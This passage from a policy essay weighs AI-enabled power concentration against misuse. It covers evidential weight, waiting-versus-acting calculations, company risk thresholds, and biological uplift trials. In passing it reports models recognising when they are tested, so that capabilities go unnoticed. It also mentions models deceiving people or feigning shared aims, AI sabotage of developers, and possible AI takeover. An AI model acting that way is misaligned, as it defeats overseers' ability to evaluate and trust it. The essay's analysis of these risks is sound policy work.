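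So the speed-up is relevant evidence, as is the absence of a decisive advantage. If the speed-up is three times as likely in a world where such an advantage is coming as in one where it isn't, seeing it should raise a 10 percent probability of that advantage to 25 percent. The factor of three is only an illustration, and it could easily be too high, because rapid progress gives nobody a decisive lead if rivals progress just as rapidly. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model as well. Their forecast is better evidence that very capable AI is close than that only one group will have it.

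The forecasters' record is mixed. In 2025 their group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75 percent. Before that grading, the group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) had already put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had become only slightly earlier, and the sharp change followed in November.

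Other people moved in the same direction that month. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, though it also has a section on the many sceptics. Christiano's warning is about AI that acts for itself, so it supports the forecast of rapid progress more than the fear of a human tyrant.

Looking ahead still has some value, even with forecasts this unsteady. A forecast that is wrong by years can still be a better guide than assuming AI will stay as it is. Amodei recalls that people who judged AI only by what it could do at the time took it for something like the latest consumer app.

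### Probability and the weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how probable a conclusion is from how much evidence bears on it, which he called the weight of the argument. Two urns of black and white balls illustrate the difference. One holds equal numbers of each colour, and nobody knows the proportions in the other. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but more evidence supports that figure for the urn with known contents.

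Later philosophers, including Brian Skyrms, studied a related property called resilience. A probability is resilient if it changes little when new information comes in. Suppose somebody draws a white ball three times in a row from each urn, putting it back each time. The probability that the next ball is white is still 50 percent for the urn with known contents, but it rises to 80 percent for the other urn if every proportion seemed equally likely at the start.

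Probabilities about advanced AI look much more like those for the unknown urn. The AI Futures Project's estimates changed sharply in three months, and forecasts can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116.

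Calling a risk untested is a claim about the weight of the evidence. Premise 4 of the testability objection treats this as a reason to give the risk lower priority, but the defenders can resist that step. They can admit that new evidence might easily change their 10 percent estimate and still deny that it is too high. A fragile 10 percent counts for as much as a solid one to somebody who has to choose now and wants to minimise expected harm. Thin evidence may be a reason to move an estimate towards a prior, as Karnofsky recommends, but anyone who then discounts the risk further because the evidence is thin has counted the same weakness twice.

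The weight of evidence matters more for deciding how much to spend on research and which measures to adopt. A little research can change a fragile estimate a lot, so the evidence gap is a reason to spend more on studying power concentration. It is also a reason to prefer measures that governments can undo, because next year's estimate may be very different.

Some people would still rather avoid uncertain odds, but this preference does not obviously favour work on misuse. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described how people prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know, even when the other urn gives them no worse a chance. A cautious person who thinks the probability of a decisive advantage is anywhere between 1 and 20 percent might plan for 20 percent.

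The probability of a biological catastrophe could also change a lot with new evidence. Trials add evidence about uplift, or how much AI helps people make a biological weapon, but they don't measure how many people would want to make one and have the patience for months of work. Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears about biology is that few people who could make such a weapon with AI would have that motivation or patience.

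### High stakes and small probabilities

Amodei also argues from the size of the stakes. He considers whether nuclear weapons would still deter a country with overwhelmingly better AI. Such a country might find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admits, without giving a probability, that deterrence may hold, but concludes that "it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

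Amodei makes much the same argument about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Existing enzymes might be unable to break down these organisms, which in the worst case could crowd out all other life. He accepts that dangers like this may seem unlikely but wants people to take them seriously because the consequences would be so large. AI might help somebody create mirror life deliberately, so arguing from enormous stakes can favour work on misuse as well as on power concentration.

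The standard objection to such arguments is known as Pascal's mugging, a name Eliezer Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In a typical case, a stranger threatens to harm a trillion people unless you hand over money. However small a probability you give the threat, the mugger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look like a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, though philosophers disagree about what.

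If lock-in is treated as almost unlimitedly harmful, research into how likely power grabs are can't change whether power concentration ranks above misuse. Suppose a catastrophe from misuse has a probability of 5 percent and does one unit of harm, so its expected harm is 0.05. If lock-in would be ten times as bad and has a probability of 1 percent, its expected harm is 0.10 and it ranks higher. Evidence that cut its probability to 0.3 percent would lower its expected harm to 0.03, and it would rank below misuse. But if lock-in would be a million times as bad, it would rank higher until its probability fell below one in 20 million, which no realistic study could show.

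Enormous stakes can also support opposite policies. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. If any small chance of permanent tyranny is decisive, it is a decisive reason both for and against that oversight. Choosing between the policies requires estimating which danger is larger, so the high stakes don't remove the need for evidence.

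The defenders' best reply is that, like the experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey, they don't think the probability is tiny. In Pascal's mugging there is no reason to believe the mugger, but people have often used new technology and loyal soldiers to take power, and several companies are openly trying to build AI that could replace most human labour. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours calls the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning". This claim is about likelihood as well as stakes, so if it is true, the objection doesn't apply. But the profile gives no figure, so readers can't tell how far new evidence would have to lower the probability before power concentration no longer ranked among the most pressing problems.

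## The case for acting on warning signs agreed in advance

People who disagree about how likely a power grab is can still agree on what to do if certain things happen. Someone who gives a decisive strategic advantage a 1 percent chance and someone who gives it 20 percent might both want inspectors inside a company whose AI had taken over all its research. The middle position builds on such agreement. Its supporters want to prepare cheaply now and promise stronger measures if named warning signs appear.

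Agreeing on warning signs in advance is a response to the "evidence dilemma" described in the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may get stuck with measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Evidence about software vulnerabilities is now solid, for example, but researchers have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory to assess risks from future capabilities. The report makes no policy recommendations, and power concentration is not among the eight risks in its executive summary.

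### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who argued in 2011 for pulling rough estimates towards a prior, later helped develop one way of handling the dilemma, which he explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, the developer will delay releasing or developing it until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire.

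His main example, for chemical and biological weapons, is a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of making and using a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may release such a model only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting that advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If the developer can't do both, it shouldn't even store the model.

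Developers can only test easier stand-ins for a real attack, so Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by requiring the safeguards once the tripwire seems near in testing.

The arrangement appeals to people with very different forecasts. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to need little more than the tests. But Karnofsky excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, which would be better handled by noticing and reacting. That seems to rule out much of the Apex story, in which executives gradually gain influence over a council, though the arrangement suits a sudden coup better.

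Commitments of this kind work only if the safeguards are ready in time. In a METR post about running a laboratory trial of biological uplift, one of the researchers advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. The filters that block dangerous questions about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that began only after a worrying result might have to delay its model or rush out a poorly tested filter. Starting early also gives the company time to stop the filter from blocking legitimate scientists' questions. The equivalent for power concentration might be a legislature drafting rules on who may command military robots, and training people to inspect the robots' software, before any army depends on them.

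Governments can also make warnings more likely. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful models, including unreleased ones, documenting the use of computing power, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

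Casper and colleagues reply directly to the testability objection, arguing that a policy based only on existing evidence will neglect whatever is hard to measure, and that companies have reasons to keep it hard to measure. Lawyers advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents could be used in court. More recently, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommended that policymakers set up reporting that would generate evidence from leading developers.

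Casper and colleagues say the main drawback of registration is some unnecessary paperwork, which they consider practically negligible. That is probably right for misuse, but registration also creates a risk of power concentration, because a government with a list of every powerful model and the computers that run it would know exactly what to take over. Sending the reports to a court or a legislature as well as the executive would reduce this risk but make leaks more likely.

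### When waiting is worth it

The economics of waiting goes back to Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which analyzes whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. The owner can preserve the land now and still build on it next year, but can't restore it after building. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for somebody who doesn't mind taking risks.

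For AI, this argument favours early action because of lock-in, but it also favours waiting, because a rigid law or a powerful new agency may also be hard to undo. Waiting has this extra value only if the information arrives in time to use it.

A simple example shows how much depends on that last condition. All its numbers are invented. A threat has a 5 percent chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 5. Acting now costs 0.3 and removes 20 percent of the risk, for a net gain of

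5 × 0.20 − 0.3 = 0.7

Waiting for a warning allows a better-aimed response that removes 50 percent of the risk, but only if the warning comes in time. If the threat is real, the chance of a timely warning is q. The response again carries a loss of 0.3, incurred whenever a warning sounds, and false alarms occur in 10 percent of cases where there is no threat.

- Expected harm prevented: 0.05 × q × 50 = 2.5q
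- Cost of responding to true warnings: 0.05 × q × 0.3 = 0.015q
- Cost of responding to false alarms: 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.0285

The net gain from waiting is therefore 2.485q − 0.0285. It equals 0.7 when q = 0.7285 ÷ 2.485, or about 0.29. Waiting is better than acting now if the chance of a timely warning is above about 29 percent, and worse if it is below.

The result depends heavily on how well a late response works. If it removed only 30 percent of the risk instead of 50, waiting would need a 49 percent chance of a timely warning to break even. False alarms matter much less here because the response imposes so little burden. Even if they occurred in half the cases without a threat, the break-even chance would rise only to 34 percent.

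Acting now and responding to a later warning can often be combined. Suppose that acting now still removes 20 percent of the risk, and that a response to a timely warning then removes half of what remains. The table gives the expected loss, meaning harm plus costs, under each policy. The expected loss from doing nothing is 5.

| Chance of a timely warning | Act now only | Wait only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
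| 10 percent | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| 29 percent | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 60 percent | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

Taking some measures now and more if the agreed warning signs appear is better than only waiting, however likely a warning is. It is also better than only acting now if the chance of a warning is above about 1.4 percent. This is the best argument for the middle position, and it holds as long as the early measures are cheap and don't get in the way of later ones. A badly written early law could do so, for example by leading legislators to think they had dealt with the problem and stop watching for signs.

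The example doesn't justify early action against every imaginable threat. With these costs, early measures must remove more than 6 percent of the risk to be worthwhile. If they remove 20 percent, the threat must have at least a 1.5 percent chance of being real for them to be worthwhile. For power concentration, the 6 percent threshold could be hard to reach, since 80,000 Hours admits that nobody yet knows what works.

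### Whether a warning would come in time

For misuse, a timely warning seems fairly likely. Some attackers would probably fail or do limited damage before anyone caused a catastrophe, and governments could respond to those attempts. Researchers can also repeat their trials. The METR post proposes a large biological trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. The trial it describes cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a large AI company.

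But that trial also took four people more than a year to set up and run, and companies launched four leading models in the meantime. The researcher accepts such delays only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. A company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. The *2026 International AI Safety Report* adds that models now recognise tests more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. The first serious attack also might not be small. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that those successes had led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

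People planning to seize power would try to hide any warning signs. A company could keep its strongest model for its own use, and officials could classify how they used theirs. But some steps are hard to hide. Putting an army's machines under one person's control requires changing who can give them orders, and officers, lawyers and suppliers would probably notice. Whether the public then heard about it would depend partly on protections for whistleblowers, which Casper and colleagues recommend.

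Such signs are also ambiguous, because governments reorganise military commands for ordinary reasons. Suppose that a seizure of power has the same 5 percent chance as the threat in the example, that a timely warning comes in 20 percent of the real cases, and that false alarms occur in 30 percent of the others. Only about 3 percent of alarms would then be real. A response with drawbacks equal to 0.3 units of harm, such as a parliamentary inquiry, would still be worth it, because it would prevent 0.5 units of expected harm and its expected drawbacks would be about 0.09 units. A drastic response with drawbacks of 3 units would not, since its expected drawbacks would be about 0.89 units. With signs this poor, an alarm should lead to a closer look, and anything as disruptive as suspending a commander should require stronger evidence.

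Nobody has measured the chance of a timely warning for either risk. It seems plausible that the chance is well above 29 percent for misuse and well below that for power concentration. If so, the difference in evidence supports the opposite conclusion from the one drawn in the testability objection. Other things being equal, waiting is safer for the risk that researchers can keep measuring.

The two risks also differ in who would have to respond. An AI company that finds its model could help terrorists has good reason to fix the problem. But if the danger is that the company's own leaders will seize power, those leaders may be the ones who receive the warning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Someone outside the company, such as a court, a legislature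 or an independent auditor, would need to watch for the agreed warning signs of power concentration.

### What company frameworks cover

In 2025, according to the *2026 International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Most of these plans remain voluntary, though some governments have begun to turn parts of them into law. The plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set no threshold for power concentration.

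OpenAI's rules nearly make the testability objection company policy. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the danger is measurable as well as plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It tracks three areas that it believes meet this standard: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a bloodless coup might not count. Capabilities that fall short can go on a research list, and the company tries to develop better measurements for them. The list's five entries include nuclear threats and a model's ability to copy itself, but none concerns political power.

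The companies get closest to the subject with what they call harmful manipulation. Google uses the term for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* still lists it as one of three kinds of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI decided in April 2025 to deal with manipulation through its terms of service, which restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and by monitoring for violations.

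A year later OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law. The framework covers election interference and other campaigns to undermine democratic processes. It sorts cyber and weapons capabilities into three tiers of increasing danger but has no such tiers for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is often easier to handle by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. Manipulation is also only one possible route to power, since a general who controlled loyal robots wouldn't need to persuade anybody.

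The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and the fourth concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic's reasons for the fourth include "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". For models that cross the fourth threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer restrict its own insiders, including the chief executive, so that none of them could use the AI to cause a catastrophe. This is the closest the three frameworks come to a safeguard against a company coup, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it on its own.

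It is odd that Anthropic has two thresholds for weapons terrorists might use and none for a seizure of power, since Amodei, its chief executive, worries more about seizures of power than about terrorists. Ease of measurement doesn't fully explain the choice, because Anthropic also has no threshold for cyberattacks, which are among the easiest capabilities to test.

A threshold can depend on how an AI system is deployed instead of on a test of what the model can do. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends partly on how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access it has to sensitive assets. A threshold for power concentration could work the same way and apply, for instance, once an army relied on AI systems that a handful of people could redirect without anyone else's consent. Checking that would require inspecting the command system, but it could be done without an uplift trial.

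### What happens when a sign appears

Some of these commitments have now been tested in real cases. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The warning came within days of the evaluations and before the model's release.

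OpenAI's response was weaker than a reader of its 2025 framework might have expected. The company had written that at the Critical level it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new controls, but it continued other development. OpenAI could reply that it was specifying the safeguards as it went and hadn't established that the model was at the Critical level. Even so, outsiders couldn't tell from the announcement whether the company had met its own standard for continuing.

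Anthropic (2026) reviewed its experience in February and found mixed results. It had built stronger safeguards because of its commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

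This makes it less likely that a tripwire will settle arguments about power concentration, since biological risk has better tests than almost any other risk. It also shows the value of deciding in advance how to respond to an unclear result. Both companies treated "we can't rule it out" as a reason to add safeguards.

Competition weakens the commitments further. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic used to promise adequate safeguards whatever its competitors did, but now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The research organisation GovAI judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about such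 limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

One of Anthropic's remaining promises applies if it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. In that case, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. A decisive strategic advantage would probably begin in a situation like this, so the promise is relevant to power concentration even though Anthropic doesn't present it that way. Anthropic itself would judge whether the conditions held. It may be close to the threshold, which can be met by a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress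 had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which would put the company at or near the threshold, depending on the baseline.

People can also explain away a warning sign once it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what tripwire somebody might have set in 2020. A natural one would have been an AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done this or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should pause, as they would have promised to do. A sceptic can reasonably answer that someone writing in 2020 couldn't have known how limited the deceptive models would be or how artificial some of the tests would be. But a similar answer will be available for almost any vague tripwire. Karnofsky's version leaves less room for it because it specifies $50,000, six months and a 10 percent chance of success.

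## What biological uplift trials say about the risk of a catastrophe

Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons is roughly a 10 percent chance that an AI model's advice would enable a novice to make and use one. Nobody can ethically measure whether a model has reached it, so researchers can only test harmless versions of some of the tasks. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems at a computer as those without it, but no more likely to complete a series of tasks in a laboratory.

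### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Over eight weeks the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For this group, they switched off the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of.

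The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and getting cells to produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the supplied materials they needed.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). One more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial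 had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

AI looked more useful on single tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people grew the cells, against 55.3 percent in the other group, and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, even with a one-sided test, which counts only benefits and so makes significance easier to reach. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions.

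Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how rare success had been, so it deserves less trust than the main comparison. They also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through the steps one after another, and a few extra people who started well could produce a lead at many of them.

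Small gains at single tasks could add up over a long project. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. But the same statistical model gave a ratio of only 1.3 for the three core tasks together. One possible reason is that the few people who finish all three are the most able and need the least help.

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, describes the result as fairly good evidence against a large effect in mid-2025, with signs of modest help. That seems right. The paper also notes that the conditions were deliberately very hard for novices, which leaves open how much AI would help people who had some instruction.

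An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days trying to get bacteria to produce a protein, and one group had an AI reasoning model as well as the internet. The researchers saw some signs that AI helped, but with only ten people, one unusually able participant could have produced them.

### Why AI helps more at a computer

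*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect for tasks done entirely on a computer. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tests relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked either with AI or without it throughout. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

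Novices with AI also did better than experts on three of the four test sets that experts had attempted, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. According to the critical newsletter post *Novice Uplift?*, the novices were still wrong most of the time. Their accuracy was 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, a gain of about 12 percentage points. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so Zhang and colleagues must have calculated the headline ratio in some other way. By either ratio, AI made a large difference.

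The most obvious explanation for the weaker laboratory result is that text can't teach hands-on skills. Keeping cells free of contamination or noticing when they look unhealthy takes tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up by practising beside somebody experienced. Both groups in the Boston trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

But many participants had also received bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21 percent) completed the assembly, which suggested that most had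 failed at the hands-on part. The notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent.

Some of the people who used the wrong pieces would no doubt have failed at the lab work anyway. But the distinction between bad advice and lack of practice matters for predicting what newer models will do. If lack of practice were the only barrier, better models might help novices rather slowly, but the next release can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better.

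Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice early in an experiment can ruin everything that follows, and a novice may not find out for days. Experts write test questions, so the questions already include the right technical terms and the relevant facts. A novice with a failed experiment has to notice what went wrong and describe it before an AI model can help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (a wet lab is one where people handle real samples) similarly warns that tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

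Many participants probably also used the models badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the Boston trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly better at growing cells, so it isn't obvious that more practice with AI would have changed the result.

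### Tests with trained scientists

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which report their tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In these tests, people write plans that nobody carries out.

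In one trial, biologists with access to Claude Mythos Preview wrote protocols for a virology task. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.6 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 probably wasn't a worse assistant than Opus 4.5, so a difference of one failure may be mostly noise. The improvement with Mythos Preview is only slightly larger.

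In June 2026 Anthropic reported a test of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. The teams planned catastrophic scenarios on paper and said the model gave them moderate to high uplift at most stages, though less in acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. All five teams had the model, so the reported uplift is their own impression rather than a measured difference between groups.

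Anthropic got its strongest sign of expert-level help from a benign exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had a specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. With so few teams, one strong pair can change which group comes out ahead. Still, both exercises suggest that AI made up for much of the generalists' missing knowledge.

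Expertise still helped people catch the model's errors. Mythos 5.1 got some calculations wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some of its figures were guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. The novices near Boston had the same problem. The biologists who tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

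Anthropic uses these tests to help decide whether a model crosses either of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. It crosses the higher one if it can substitute for the world's few leading specialists in developing new weapons. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 or 5.1 crosses the lower threshold, and it applies safeguards as if both did. It concluded that neither crosses the higher one, but said this judgment was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, treats that model the same way.

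Outsiders have questioned how Anthropic decides whether a model crosses its higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, doesn't cross it. In a research exercise, teams of scientists wrote reports with the model's help, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But Mowshowitz asks what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks for larger tests with people and for independent risk assessments. Both requests are reasonable, because people can easily explain away results when a threshold is vague.

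Other companies have published weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. The company compared Beam with a rival model, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither gives novices material uplift. It also reports that the sample was small and that one participant was an extreme outlier. A trial too small to rank two models usually can't rule out much about either, unless nearly all the plans were hopeless.

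### What the trials leave out

None of these trials tested trained biologists in a laboratory. One of the researchers behind the Boston trial writes in the METR post that it directly covered only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. A team of experts trying to design something new would be much harder to study, because experts are difficult to recruit, there is no established protocol to measure their success against, and the research itself could be dangerous.

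*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that novice uplift is the wrong measure for threats to humanity's survival, because AI will become dangerously useful to experts before it does to novices. This is plausible for the worst attacks. But there are far more novices than experts, so a small increase in each novice's chance of success could still matter if enough of them tried.

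The laboratory results are also old by the standards of AI. The participants near Boston mostly used models available in June 2025, and got GPT-5 only in August. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model in the original study of a practical virology test scored 43.8 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities. Anthropic reported 58 percent for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, on a slightly updated version of the test. Since the earlier models had already beaten the experts on the test without helping novices much in the laboratory, we can't infer from the higher score how a new trial would turn out. Reflection says its laboratory trials with more capable models are at an early stage.

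Models may eventually need less human help with laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to complete as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms. If AI could run automated equipment reliably, a trial of how well people follow its advice would miss an important route to a weapon.

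The Boston trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, make a dangerous virus, produce enough of it or release it. They worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine the results into one project. Karnofsky's 10 percent refers to the whole path from first idea to attack, so the trial's success rates of 5 to 7 percent would be much too high as estimates for that path.

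METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect of AI. They could overstate it because an attacker would probably have to get past a model's safeguards and avoid the police, while participants had unfiltered models and no need for secrecy. They could understate it because an attacker might spend months learning to use the models, while participants had four hours of training and weren't allowed to study at home. They could also understate it because other companies may build better tools around a model after its release.

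AI might also change how many people try. It could encourage attempts by making the work look manageable, and in the Boston trial more people with AI started the tasks. It could also discourage attempts, since the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined between the second and eighth weeks.

### From a laboratory result to a catastrophe

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from these results requires a judgment about everything the trials left out. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to make that judgment for the Boston trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 30 were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. The 77 forecasters first predicted how many participants would complete all three core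 tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12 percent | 27 percent |
| Median superforecaster | 8 percent | 16 percent |
| Median virologist | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| Actual result | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent |

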